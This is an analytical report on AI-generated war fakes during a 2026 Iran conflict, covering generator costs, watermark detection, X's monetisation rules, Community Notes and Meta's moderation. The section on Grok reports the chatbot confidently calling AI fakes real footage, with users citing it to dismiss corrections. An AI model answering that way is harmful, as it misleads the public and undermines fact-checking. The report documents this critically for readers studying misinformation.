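Veo 3 came out weeks before the 12-day war. According to Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, it could produce street noise and dialogue as well as pictures from a text prompt. Google later opened a trial to subscribers on its $19.99 plan and extended Veo 3 to more than 70 countries. The announcement, *Break the silence with Veo 3*, has no date, so it's unclear how many people could use the tool by 13 June 2025. Some fakes from that war carried Veo's watermark, but cheaper and older generators probably made many of the others.

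Access widened quickly after that. Axios' *Google aims to be top banana in AI image editing* (2025) reported that free users of Google's Gemini app could make up to 100 edits a day with Nano Banana, and paying users up to 1,000. Sora 2 was also free, with what OpenAI called generous limits.

Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, then brought video generation into X, so users could make and post a clip without leaving the site. The per-second prices that software developers pay give a rough idea of the cost. xAI's *grok-imagine-video* lists 7 cents a second for the sharper of two formats, or 70 cents for a ten-second clip. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives prices that work out to $2 for ten seconds with Google's Veo 3.1 and $5 with OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. It also reports that generating a video took an average of 110 seconds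 with Grok Imagine and 448 with Sora 2 Pro.

xAI announced that Grok Imagine had produced 1.245 billion videos in the 30 days before 2 February 2026, TechSpot (2026) reported. Surely very few of them had anything to do with war. But if just one in a million had been a fake about Iran, two weeks at that rate would have produced nearly 600 of them, more than five times as many as the New York Times found from all tools combined. By the time the war began, then, the capacity of the tools hardly limited the number of fakes. What mattered more was how many people wanted to make them.

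### Why battle scenes became so cheap

Face-swapping changes who appears in an existing video, so it can't help someone fake a skyscraper fire that was never filmed. In 2022, that person would have had to find an old clip that looked similar, record one in the video game Arma 3 or learn to use visual effects software. With a video generator, they can describe a burning tower and a fleeing crowd in a sentence, and the software produces the footage and the sound of people screaming.

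Failed attempts also became cheap. At xAI's prices, generating the same explosion ten times costs $7 and takes less than 20 minutes, and the user needs to post only the best version.

Battle scenes are also easier to fake convincingly than famous faces, because hardly anyone knows what a particular explosion looked like. Smoke and darkness hide mistakes. Viewers expect phone footage of an attack to be short and shaky, so a limit of eight or ten seconds per clip isn't much of a handicap.

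People could also illustrate a rumour when no real footage existed. The National (2026) describes posts claiming that Iran had bought inflatable tanks from China to trick its enemies into wasting missiles. The posts often included an AI video of a tank inflating, and users shared them thousands of times.

Real places are harder to fake, because viewers can compare the clip with a map or a photograph. Thai fact-checkers caught the video of the Burj Khalifa on fire this way. But newer tools can build a clip from a photograph, not just from words. Sora's app could do this, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025), and so could Grok Imagine. A user can supply a genuine picture of a street and ask for an explosion in it. Somebody may have done this as early as June 2025 with the clip of Evin prison's gates, which contained still pictures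 from 2021.

### Why counting fingers stopped working

For a few years, people could often recognise an AI image by the deformed hands in it. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) of the German broadcaster DW examine a picture supposedly of Iranian protesters in November 2022. Several people in it have deformed fingers, some of which look like wood.

The picture came from SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency whose images reached newsrooms across Europe through a French agency. In March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran because it suspected some were AI-manipulated. The broadcaster RTL, the magazine Der Spiegel and DW had published SalamPix images.

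Some of the 2026 images still have the kinds of errors found in older fakes. One, which supposedly shows a missile strike in Tehran, has writing in no known language, windows that bulge like bubbles and vehicles that match no existing model. In another, a gunman wears two different shoes. The editors who used such images presumably didn't zoom in. DW alone receives an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day.

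So the errors hadn't disappeared by 2026, but they had become less common and easier to avoid. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) advertises accurate, legible lettering, which removes one of the most useful signs of a fake. OpenAI says earlier video models would break the laws of physics to satisfy a prompt, such as by making a missed basketball jump into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 the ball bounces off the backboard. The same improvement should make falling debris look more natural. Both sources were promoting their companies' products, but the general trend isn't in doubt.

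Normal hands are no longer a reason to trust a picture. Abnormal hands are also weaker evidence of a fake than they used to be, because people now run genuine photographs through AI tools that distort the fingers.

### Satellite pictures of damage

On 28 February 2026 the Tehran Times relayed on X, without pictures, a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that they had destroyed an American radar in Qatar built to track ballistic missiles at a range of 5,000 kilometres. Another X account posted a fake image of the wrecked radar. Lead Stories (2026), which examined that image, reported that neither officials nor new satellite images had confirmed the strike by 3 March.

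The Tehran Times also posted two satellite pictures that supposedly showed the radar before and after the attack. The post drew more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026). The first picture is a genuine Google Earth view of the Bahrain naval base, and the second is the AI-altered version that BBC Verify exposed. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) reports that the second picture also contains buildings that are missing from the first.

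Iran did attack the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images show damage there, including to a white dome that appears in the Tehran Times pair. Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes told The National that an AI mock-up of damage to the base, possibly this one, turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened". But DW cited an analysis that found repetitive debris in the Tehran Times picture and damage that didn't fit the way such radars are built. Even if a fake like this turns out to be roughly right, it isn't evidence, because the damage in it is invented.

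Satellite pictures are easier to fake with AI because they have no faces, hands or movement, and anyone can take a real one from Google Earth or Bing Maps as a starting point. Most viewers also have little idea what a real one should look like. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image, "most likely nobody will notice". Brady Africk, an analyst of public imagery, thinks many people trust these pictures because satellites are complicated, although that doesn't make the pictures any harder to fake.

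Fake satellite images are older than generative AI. Russia faked satellite imagery of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and similar fakes appeared during the clashes between India and Pakistan in 2025. Some of the 2026 fakes may not have needed AI. An X account posing as the Chinese satellite intelligence company MizarVision posted a black-and-white image of a burning refinery in Qatar, in which every plume of smoke is at nearly the same stage. DW concluded that somebody had copied the plumes onto a real image, which ordinary photo-editing software can do.

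The experts DW interviewed said such fakes had become far more widespread in this war, but there is no count to compare with June 2025. Better tools only partly explain the reported increase. Commercial satellite companies were also restricting access to their sharpest pictures of the region, which left fewer genuine images to check the fakes against.

### Photographs with invented detail

The picture of a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti local is the best-known AI-altered photograph of the war, and several media outlets published it. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, explain how AFP's fact-checkers traced it. They found a SynthID watermark in the picture, which pointed to Google's AI. But a video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, when reports said Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes, and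 satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP then found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram that was identical except that it was blurry.

Somebody had apparently used an AI tool to sharpen the picture. Such a tool can't recover a face that the camera didn't record, so it generates a plausible one. In this case it also seems to have left a finger off each hand.

Sharpening an image can change its meaning. In January 2026 an AI-enhanced frame from a video of immigration agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people thought they saw a weapon in the enhanced frame. During the Iran war, users shared a picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq. The original shows the same scene with a far smaller fire and duller colours.

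Whoever made the Erbil picture may have wanted to exaggerate the attack, while whoever sharpened the picture of the pilot may have meant only to help. Both pictures would count as AI in most tallies, as would wholly invented scenes. Nano Banana, which made such edits free and easy, appeared two months after the 12-day war ended. AI-altered photographs may therefore explain part of the small rise in AI's share since then, though nobody seems to have counted them separately.

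### What a watermark can and cannot show

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google's system adds SynthID, an invisible watermark, by making tiny changes to a picture after the AI model has finished it. The paper stresses that tracing an image's origin is a different task from detecting AI in general.

A positive result means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a file, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. The result can be the same for an invented explosion, a real base with added ruins and a real pilot with a sharpened face. Fact-checkers still have to find the original to tell these apart, as AFP did. For video, the checker also reports which segments of the picture or sound carry the mark. This could help with a clip that combines real footage and an AI voice, if the voice came from Google's tools.

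A negative result is even less informative, because a fake made with Grok or Sora would carry no Google watermark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026, nearly three months into the war, and people have to check them with OpenAI's own tool because Google's doesn't recognise them. Before that, OpenAI attached a signed record of origin to its image files. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) concedes that this record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file.

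The SynthID mark usually survives resizing and compression, but repeated changes can destroy it, and a very small edit may never receive one. Determined people may also remove or forge it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Someone can also try to discredit a genuine photograph without attacking the watermark, by making a modest edit with Google's AI and sharing the result, which will probably test positive.

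The checking tool also had a serious fault. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when a user uploaded several files in one Gemini chat, the chatbot repeated its result for the first file. It could therefore report that a real photograph was AI-made or fail to flag a fake. Google fixed this in July 2026, but it's unclear how long the problem had existed, so it may have affected some checks during the war.

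Watermarks also complicate the comparison between wars. On 20 November 2025, Google began letting everyone check images for its SynthID watermark (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Until then, only journalists and other media professionals in a test programme could use the detector. Fact-checkers could therefore identify fakes made with Google's tools more easily in March 2026 than in June 2025, which may inflate the measured AI share in the later war and make those tools look more dominant than they were.

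### The end of Sora

OpenAI's closure of its Sora video app was the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of the tools. EDMO suggested the closure as one reason fact-checks of AI-generated content fell from 338 in March 2026 to 236 in April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power that OpenAI wanted for other work. The company apparently wasn't reacting to war fakes, so a drop in fakes after the closure would be fairly good evidence that the tool had mattered.

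But the dates don't fit well. OpenAI announced the decision on 24 March, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website closed on 26 April, so people could still use Sora for most of the month in which the fakes declined. Some may have left after the announcement, but interest had faded long before. By January, the month when EDMO's AI share first reached 20%, the app had dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts focus* (2026).

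The AI share fell again in May, the first full month without the app, as one would expect if Sora had been important. But the share recovered in June and was still higher in September than in April, although the app never came back. Other companies' apps could still use Sora's technology until 24 September, so the recovery doesn't quite rule out an effect.

The rival explanation is that attention to the war had faded. EDMO listed the lack of big events before it mentioned Sora. Fact-checks about the war fell from 665 in March to 174 in April. If AI had kept its estimated March shares, 25% of the fact-checks about the war and 17% of the rest, April would have had about 293 AI fact-checks. Fading attention would therefore explain 45 of the drop of 102, a little under half.

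This result depends heavily on the March estimate. If AI was equally common in fact-checks about the war and about other subjects, the war's decline explains almost none of the drop. If AI featured in 34% of the war fact-checks, the top of the estimated range, the war's decline explains the whole drop.

Sora's closure may have contributed to whatever remains, but so may the lack of other big stories. April's main new subject for AI fakes was NASA's Artemis II mission, which revived conspiracy theories about the Moon landings.

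People who wanted to make fake videos also had alternatives to Sora. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reported that, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Musk said xAI was "doubling down" on its own generator. Clips already made with Sora could also keep circulating.

A better test would compare videos with still images, since Sora's closure should have reduced only the videos, but EDMO's monthly totals don't separate the two. Even a clear result would show only what happens when one of several good video generators disappears. The opening weeks of the Gaza war, when people mostly shared old footage, are a better guide to what they do without any of them.

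## What had changed in how fakes spread and earned money?

In July 2023, about three months before the Gaza war, X began paying users for the attention their posts attract. AI fakes were still rare when that war began, so the payments alone can't explain the later rise. But the payments gave people a reason to post dramatic war footage, and better AI tools later let them generate the footage they wanted.

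The table compares conditions on X and on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, at the start of each war.

| | Ukraine, February 2022 | Gaza, October 2023 | 12-day war, June 2025 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmarks for sale on X | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue sharing on X | No | Yes | Yes, with a new formula | Yes, from a larger pool |
| Community Notes on X | Not yet worldwide | Worldwide | Worldwide | Worldwide, some written by AI |
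| Grok answers questions in replies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's US fact-checking programme | Yes | Yes | No, user notes instead | No, user notes instead |

### Before and after October 2023

When Russia invaded Ukraine, X was still called Twitter, and users couldn't buy a checkmark. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. He then removed the old checkmarks, which had helped users judge whom to trust, and invited back banned conspiracy theorists, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic of AI-Generated War Footage*. A checkmark now comes with a paid Premium subscription, which also makes an account's posts more visible.

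At first, an account on X needed 15 million impressions (appearances of a post on somebody's screen) within three months to qualify for revenue sharing, TechSpot reported. In August 2023, X lowered the threshold to 5 million and the minimum payout from $50 to $10, according to Nairametrics (2023). By that October, people could already earn money from fake footage of Gaza, and they mostly shared old clips with false captions.

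X changed its payments to creators twice before the Iran war. Until November 2024, they depended on the adverts that verified users saw in the replies to a post. After that, they depended on engagement from Premium subscribers, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *X (Twitter) Ads Revenue Sharing*. The Mainstream's *X rolls out expanded monetization push and major rewards for creators* (2026) reported that X announced on 17 January 2026 that it was doubling the pool of money. X said subscription growth had made this possible. Individual payouts needn't have doubled, because more accounts may also have been competing for the money.

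AI's share of war fact-checks reached about 20% before the payment pool doubled and rose only slightly afterwards. That is weak evidence against the payments as a cause, because an old clip earns as much as an AI fake with the same audience. More money should encourage fakes of every kind, and fact-checkers would miss much of the increase because their hours are limited.

AI fakes also spread widely outside X, which is a better reason not to put too much weight on its payments. The AI fakes of weeping Ukrainian soldiers in November 2025 came from a TikTok account, and AI's share of EDMO's fact-checks rose that winter, with subjects ranging from farmers' protests to Christmas.

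Meta's main change came in January 2025, when it announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States. In April it launched a system of user notes there, using X's open-source software (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). The change may have let more fakes through in the United States. But Meta still uses fact-checkers elsewhere, so this can't directly explain the rise in EDMO's figures, which come from European organisations.

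### How a fake video earns money on X

X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* sets out the rules of the programme, which ran until 7 September 2026. To earn money through it from a fake, such as an AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, an account needed a Premium subscription, at least 500 verified followers and 5 million impressions in the previous three months. One very successful fake could meet the impressions requirement alone, since the AI video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing had over 12 million views within about a day. The account's owner also had to pass an identity check and be in a supported country.

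Once X had accepted the account, its earnings depended mainly on how many verified users saw its posts in their home feeds. A subscriber who recognised the missile video as fake counted the same as one who believed it. Views from people on more expensive subscriptions could count for more, and X could weight videos differently from text. X processed payouts every two weeks, with a minimum of $30.

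Nobody seems to have reported how much any fake about the Iran war earned. X doesn't publish a rate per view, and a public view count doesn't show how many viewers were subscribers. A video with 10 million views could therefore have earned its owner a useful sum or very little.

The best evidence that people made war fakes for money comes from Nikita Bier, X's head of product. In the first days of the war, he said his team had found a man in Pakistan who was using 31 hacked accounts to post AI war videos. The man had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or similar on 27 February, the day before the war began (or perhaps the same night, depending on the time zone). Hacked accounts are useful for this because they may already have the followers X requires for payment. Free Press Journal's *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts* reported that X suspended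 the accounts and moved to cut off their payments. It's unclear whether they had earned anything by then.

Bier described such operators as "just broke people" chasing revenue-sharing money, ThePrint reported. In a reply quoted in NewKerala's *X Cracks Down on Pakistan-Based AI War Video Network Spreading Misinformation*, he said 99% of cases were attempts to exploit the payments. His team had also removed "IDF Girl" accounts, named after Israel's army, that were run from Pakistan. Operators on both sides support his explanation, since propagandists would probably stick to one side.

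But the 99% figure comes from a quick reply on X, without a published count to support it, and can only describe the accounts his team had noticed. The networks that ISD studied, whose posts drew over a billion views, consistently supported Iran. A Tech Transparency Project report, which Chopra and colleagues cite, also found more than two dozen Premium accounts belonging to Iranian officials and state-controlled media. These account holders were paying X, and they presumably valued the extra visibility more than any payout.

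### The rule of 3 March

On the fourth day of the war, Bier announced that X would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them. A second violation would exclude them permanently. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* noted that this was X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content.

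The rule took away only the money. The videos could stay online, as 404 Media pointed out. X would look for violations through Community Notes on the posts and through metadata or other signals that AI tools leave in a file.

Much of the false material fell outside the rule, which mentioned only videos and so didn't cover AI-altered satellite pictures or the photograph of the kneeling pilot. Gizmodo noted that Bier hadn't mentioned recycled or game footage either, and hadn't specified how prominent a disclosure had to be. Someone who wanted to keep earning could switch from AI videos to old clips without breaking the rule.

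Sarah Rogers, a senior US State Department official, praised the policy as a "great complement" to Community Notes, because notes reduce the reach of inaccurate posts and therefore what they earn. In *Briefing* (2026), Silverman and Mantzarlis call her reaction striking, since she had helped restrict US travel for five people who research disinformation or help regulate platforms.

Joe Bodnar of ISD saw no sign that the rule was discouraging anyone. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike on Israel, which came from an account with a checkmark and got more views than Bier's announcement. Bodnar spoke within about two weeks of the announcement, so his examples don't show whether the rule worked later.

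Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-wrote *Briefing*, considered the rule a reasonable countermeasure but doubted that X could enforce it well. People can remove metadata, and visible notes are fairly rare. He thought X was unlikely to catch most of the guilty users while penalising few innocent ones.

The businessman Grant Cardone, one of the most prominent people to share an AI fake, posted a video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. Bier publicly asked him to label it, but Cardone ignored the request. He presumably didn't need X's payouts, so losing them for 90 days was a weak threat. Researchers told AFP that a vast number of the people posting AI content on X weren't in the revenue-sharing programme.

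### What X did next

X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts had lost their payments, and it doesn't seem to have published a figure since. In July 2026 it began using Grok to find accounts that beg for likes and replies, and to remove them from revenue sharing (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). The change might have caught some people who posted war fakes, but it wasn't aimed at them.

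In September X replaced revenue sharing with its *Original Content Rewards Program*. Musk had stopped an earlier attempt to reform the payments after some of his favourite users complained, Social Media Today reported. The new program keeps the rule on war videos and excludes any post that has a visible Community Note or contains misleading content. It also bars reuploads of material from elsewhere, which would cover most recycled footage. Political and government organisations can't join.

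The ban on copied material should also make it harder to earn money by reposting someone else's AI fake. Someone who generates a new fake could still argue that it is original, although X could exclude it as misleading if anyone noticed. The new rules came six months after the March surge, and attention to the war had faded by then, so a low number of war fakes in the autumn wouldn't show that the rules worked.

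A good test of the March rule would compare how many AI war videos were posted by accounts inside and outside X's revenue-sharing programme, before and after 3 March. If money was the main motive and X enforced the rule, accounts in the programme should have posted far fewer after that date. X has the data to check this, but outsiders can't see which accounts it pays.

### Why Community Notes struggle in a war

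The March rule depended partly on Community Notes, so it was also limited by the need for raters with opposing views to agree before a note is published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that over 90% of all 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 were never published (Chopra, 2025, *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*).

That percentage makes the system look somewhat worse than it is, because some unpublished notes are wrong or add nothing, and the ratings are meant to hide those. But many good notes also go unpublished. De la Fuente and colleagues at ISD reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes around the 2024 US election. They judged 11 to be accurate and necessary, but only two of those had appeared.

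War makes it harder for raters to agree, because many have already taken a side. It also leaves little time to correct false posts. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a misleading post and its visible note, but most of a post's viewers see it within the first few hours. After two hurricanes hit the United States in 2024, only five of 50 popular false posts received a visible note, with a median delay of 46 hours. That median is based on just five posts, but notes plausibly take longer when reliable information is scarce.

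Mantzarlis found a similar pattern at the start of the Iran war. Among notes written by the evening of 2 March, he found 11 visible ones on posts with AI images or videos of the war. Those posts had over 36 million views. At least 38 other posts had only proposed notes that users couldn't see, and they had 47 million views between them. If X acted only on visible notes, it would have missed more than half of these views.

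A note was visible on about 22% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one, compared with roughly 18% in the hurricane sample. Visible notes tended to be on the more widely viewed fakes, which averaged 3.3 million views, compared with 1.2 million for posts without a visible note. Some of those 38 posts may have received one later, after more people had rated the proposed notes.

The system also depends on professional fact-checkers. Of the 49 notes in Mantzarlis's sample, 21 cited a fact-checking website. Notes can't cite fact-checks that haven't been written yet, so the shortage of fact-checkers in a crisis probably slows the volunteers too.

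Users can also organise against a note. One influencer with over 100,000 followers asked users to vote down a note about Hurricane Milton, and it disappeared after a surge of negative ratings within an hour.

X has tried to increase the number of Community Notes by letting AI systems write them. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). This could make up for fatigue among volunteers, which Indicator saw possible signs of in October 2025. But during a war, the harder problem is getting people to agree on a note, and writing more notes doesn't solve that.

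### Grok's answers

Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a video was real instead of waiting for a note. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users have been able to do this by tagging Grok in a reply since March 2025. They didn't have that option in the opening months of the Ukraine or Gaza wars.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the 12-day war. Grok's answers about an AI video of a destroyed airport sometimes switched between denying and confirming the damage within the same minute. Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, according to The New Arab. Grok also wrote that an AI video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real.

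Grok was making similar mistakes nine months later. On the first day of the 2026 war, posts mentioning Grok rose to 1.8 million, about 40% above the daily average, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Not all of these posts asked Grok to check something. On 5 March Musk encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post. Three days later Grok told users that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian attack.

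Grok also identified an AI video of rockets hitting Tel Aviv as real, and one person who had shared it cited Grok's answer to insist that it was. People can use wrong answers like this to reject corrections. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content Verification* describes another AI video, in which missiles rain down silently. Grok's English answer identified it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, while its Arabic answer attributed the video to Gaza.

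Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. Asking whether a clip shows last night's attack on Tel Aviv therefore suggests an answer. Other chatbots make such mistakes too. Full Fact regularly tested several major models on claims it was checking and found 39 major errors in the first five months of 2026, including cases where the models wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel. But Grok's answers appear publicly under the post, where others can see and repeat them.

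Grok's mistakes didn't add to the number of fakes people made, but they may have helped existing ones spread. Nobody seems to have measured by how much. Grok made mistakes during both Iran wars, so they don't distinguish one war from the other.

X introduced Grok's automatic translation in late April 2026, according to StopFake's *Grok's automatic translation in X expands the reach of disinformation*. That was too late to explain the surge in March. One of StopFake's examples, a Russian-language post with a manipulated video of Volodymyr Zelensky, received more than 20,000 likes, and the comments showed that speakers of other languages were reading it. StopFake doesn't estimate how many of the likes came from them.

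Automatic translation of posts could still affect later counts. Before it existed, someone usually had to copy a fake and write a new caption for it to reach another country. Now a single post can reach several countries, and fact-checkers in each may write about it.

### Facebook and the ruins of Haifa

On 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a video from the 12-day war (*AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, 2026). A Facebook page posing as a news source had posted the AI video on 15 June 2025. It showed wrecked buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, with the words "Live now". The page had 161,000 followers, and the video drew more than 700,000 views. The user behind the post was in the Philippines.

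Six users reported the post, but Meta's automated systems never passed it to a human reviewer. Other software queued it for fact-checkers the same day, but none of them got to it because Meta was sending them more material than they could check. The end of Meta's American fact-checking programme wasn't the reason, since the company had fact-checkers in both Israel and the Philippines.

AFP had already debunked a very similar video. Meta applies a fact-check to other copies of a video only if they are identical or nearly identical, and the text on the Haifa version may have prevented a match.

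Meta's labels didn't help either. Its systems could automatically label AI-made still images if the file contained the right metadata, but for video they relied on users to disclose that they had used AI. Somebody running a fake news page is unlikely to do that. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could add the stronger "High Risk AI" label, and they didn't look at the video until the Board chose the case in November. They then decided it was too late for a label to matter.

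The page had been eligible for Stars, a Meta programme that lets viewers send money to creators. The Board doesn't say whether the page earned anything. When the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for violations including misrepresented identity and artificially inflated engagement. Disabling the accounts removed the page and the video. In March, almost nine months after the ceasefire, the Board ruled that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label.

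The Board's seven recommendations included separate rules for AI content, better detection tools and much more frequent use of the high-risk labels. Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice, as WITNESS explains. On 8 May the company declined to write separate rules. It said it had partly implemented three recommendations, was assessing two more and was already following another, Board co-chair Mansour writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Mansour warned that a few earlier recommendations had remained "under assessment" for more than two years.

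In September, after the busiest weeks of the Iran war, the Oversight Board was still calling Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asking the company to give priority to AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

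## How much was due to this war in particular?

Several features of the 2026 war were already present in the 12-day war of June 2025, when Iran was also the weaker side and cut its internet, and Israel censored pictures of missile strikes. The biggest difference was that the 2026 war lasted longer, which accounts for most of the gap between the two wars in the number of AI fact-checks. Everything else that was new in 2026, including better tools and larger payments, can together account only for the modest rise in the weekly rate.

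The table compares four circumstances that might have raised the number of fakes.

| | Ukraine, 2022 | Gaza, 2023 | 12-day war, 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | Plentiful phone video | No free access for foreign reporters, but many pictures from residents | Iranian internet cuts, Israeli censorship | Longer internet cuts, Israeli censorship, Gulf filming bans |
| Weaker side | Ukraine | Hamas | Iran | Iran |
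| State or coordinated campaigns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main places under attack | Ukraine | Gaza and Israel | Israel and Iran | Iran, Israel, Lebanon and the Gulf states |

### Missing footage

Iran's internet traffic was 98% lower on the first day of the war than in the previous week (Lahiri, *Iran’s state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*). SBS reported that the monitoring group NetBlocks later called the shutdown the longest nationwide outage ever recorded, with access at about 1% of pre-war levels. Cloudflare (2026) saw a partial recovery in May. Neither the Ukraine war nor the Gaza war is known to have taken a whole country offline like this, according to an Al Jazeera report carried in Briefly's *Frustration grows as Iran's wartime internet shutdown breaks grim record*.

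The National (2026) reported that high-ranking officials and state media seemed to be exempt and posted frequently. On 10 March a government spokesperson said that access would go to "those who can carry our voice further". People abroad therefore saw much less from ordinary Iranians but still saw plenty from the state.

Israel's limits on reporting weren't obviously tighter in March 2026 than in June 2025. In the earlier war, broadcasters needed the military censor's written permission to broadcast from missile impact sites, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran strikes damage hard to assess under Israeli military censorship* (2025). The March 2026 rules banned reporting on impacts in or around security sites but allowed filming at civilian ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran is the first war of the social media age* (2026).

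The restrictions in the Gulf were a bigger change. Six Gulf states banned people from filming, sharing or commenting on footage of Iranian attacks, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026). Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts* describes the crackdown that followed. In the Emirates, the attorney general ordered the arrest of 35 people over "misleading content", some of it real and some AI-made. Dubai residents could go to prison for filming a real explosion, a risk that people generating fake ones abroad did not face.

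A shortage of real footage encourages every kind of fake, though, not AI fakes in particular. In June 2025 EDMO thought cheap, realistic AI video was the likely cause of the surge in AI fakes and added that scarce real footage "may have contributed". In March 2026 EDMO mentioned the shortage again, but to explain why people were sharing old clips with false captions. Wirtschafter, writing for Brookings, points out that demand for reliable information also exceeded supply at the start of the Gaza war. People filled that gap mostly with recycled footage.

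Many of the best-known AI fakes showed Tel Aviv, Dubai or American warships rather than Iran, which suggests that Iran's blackout was not the main cause. They also showed events that never happened, so people could not have filmed them even without restrictions.

Filming bans may have helped such fakes less directly. If everyone could film a skyscraper collapsing in Dubai, hundreds of clips would appear within minutes, and a single clip would look suspicious. But when the police are arresting people for filming, viewers would expect very little footage, so a single clip would be easier to believe.

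The first days of the 12-day war fit this explanation only partly. Factnameh found that residents' real footage of Tehran crowded out old pictures. The AI fakes appeared within a day, once Iran had fired missiles at Israel. Israel's limits on filming may have helped them spread, but Iran's supporters also had no successes to exaggerate until Iran struck back.

### A side that was losing

Darren Linvill of Clemson University told RTÉ that Iran knows it can't win "toe-to-toe" against the United States and Israel, so it fights a propaganda war instead. Wirtschafter also thinks AI may be especially useful to a government at such a military disadvantage. Marc Owen Jones of Northwestern University in Qatar suggests a more specific aim, telling Ward in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* that exaggerating Iran's successes arguably adds to the pressure on Gulf states to push for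 de-escalation.

AI also helped people explain away losses. On 1 March the US military released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes. Soon afterwards, AI-generated videos appeared of Iranians painting aircraft shapes on a runway, as if the strikes had hit only paintings. One had 2.1 million views by the time the detection company Cyabra listed it.

This motive helps explain why so many of the fakes favoured Iran, but not why there were more than before. Iran had the same motive in June 2025, when most of the AI fakes also favoured it. Ukraine and Hamas were also weaker than their enemies. The stronger side isn't always more honest, as the AI videos of weeping Ukrainian soldiers showed.

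### Did Iranian networks make most of the fakes?

*Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026) makes the boldest claim about who produced the fakes, attributing most of the AI videos to influence networks linked to Iran's government. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. To show scale, it cites the New York Times count of over 110 fakes and describes them all as pro-Iran. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports only that most of them were pro-Iran, and credits that judgement to Cyabra.

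Even if all 110 had favoured Iran, that wouldn't show who made them. FDD gives no figures for what the networks produced. One of its analysts, Max Lesser, told PolitiFact (Tuquero 2026) that he had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spread false claims about the war, some apparently for money.

Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) offers more data, though Cyabra sells fake-account detection and so has an interest in finding many fake accounts. It collected more than 37,000 pro-Iran items from X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, covering 28 February to 7 March. They had over 145 million views, 72% of them on TikTok. Cyabra classed 19% of the accounts it analysed as inauthentic.

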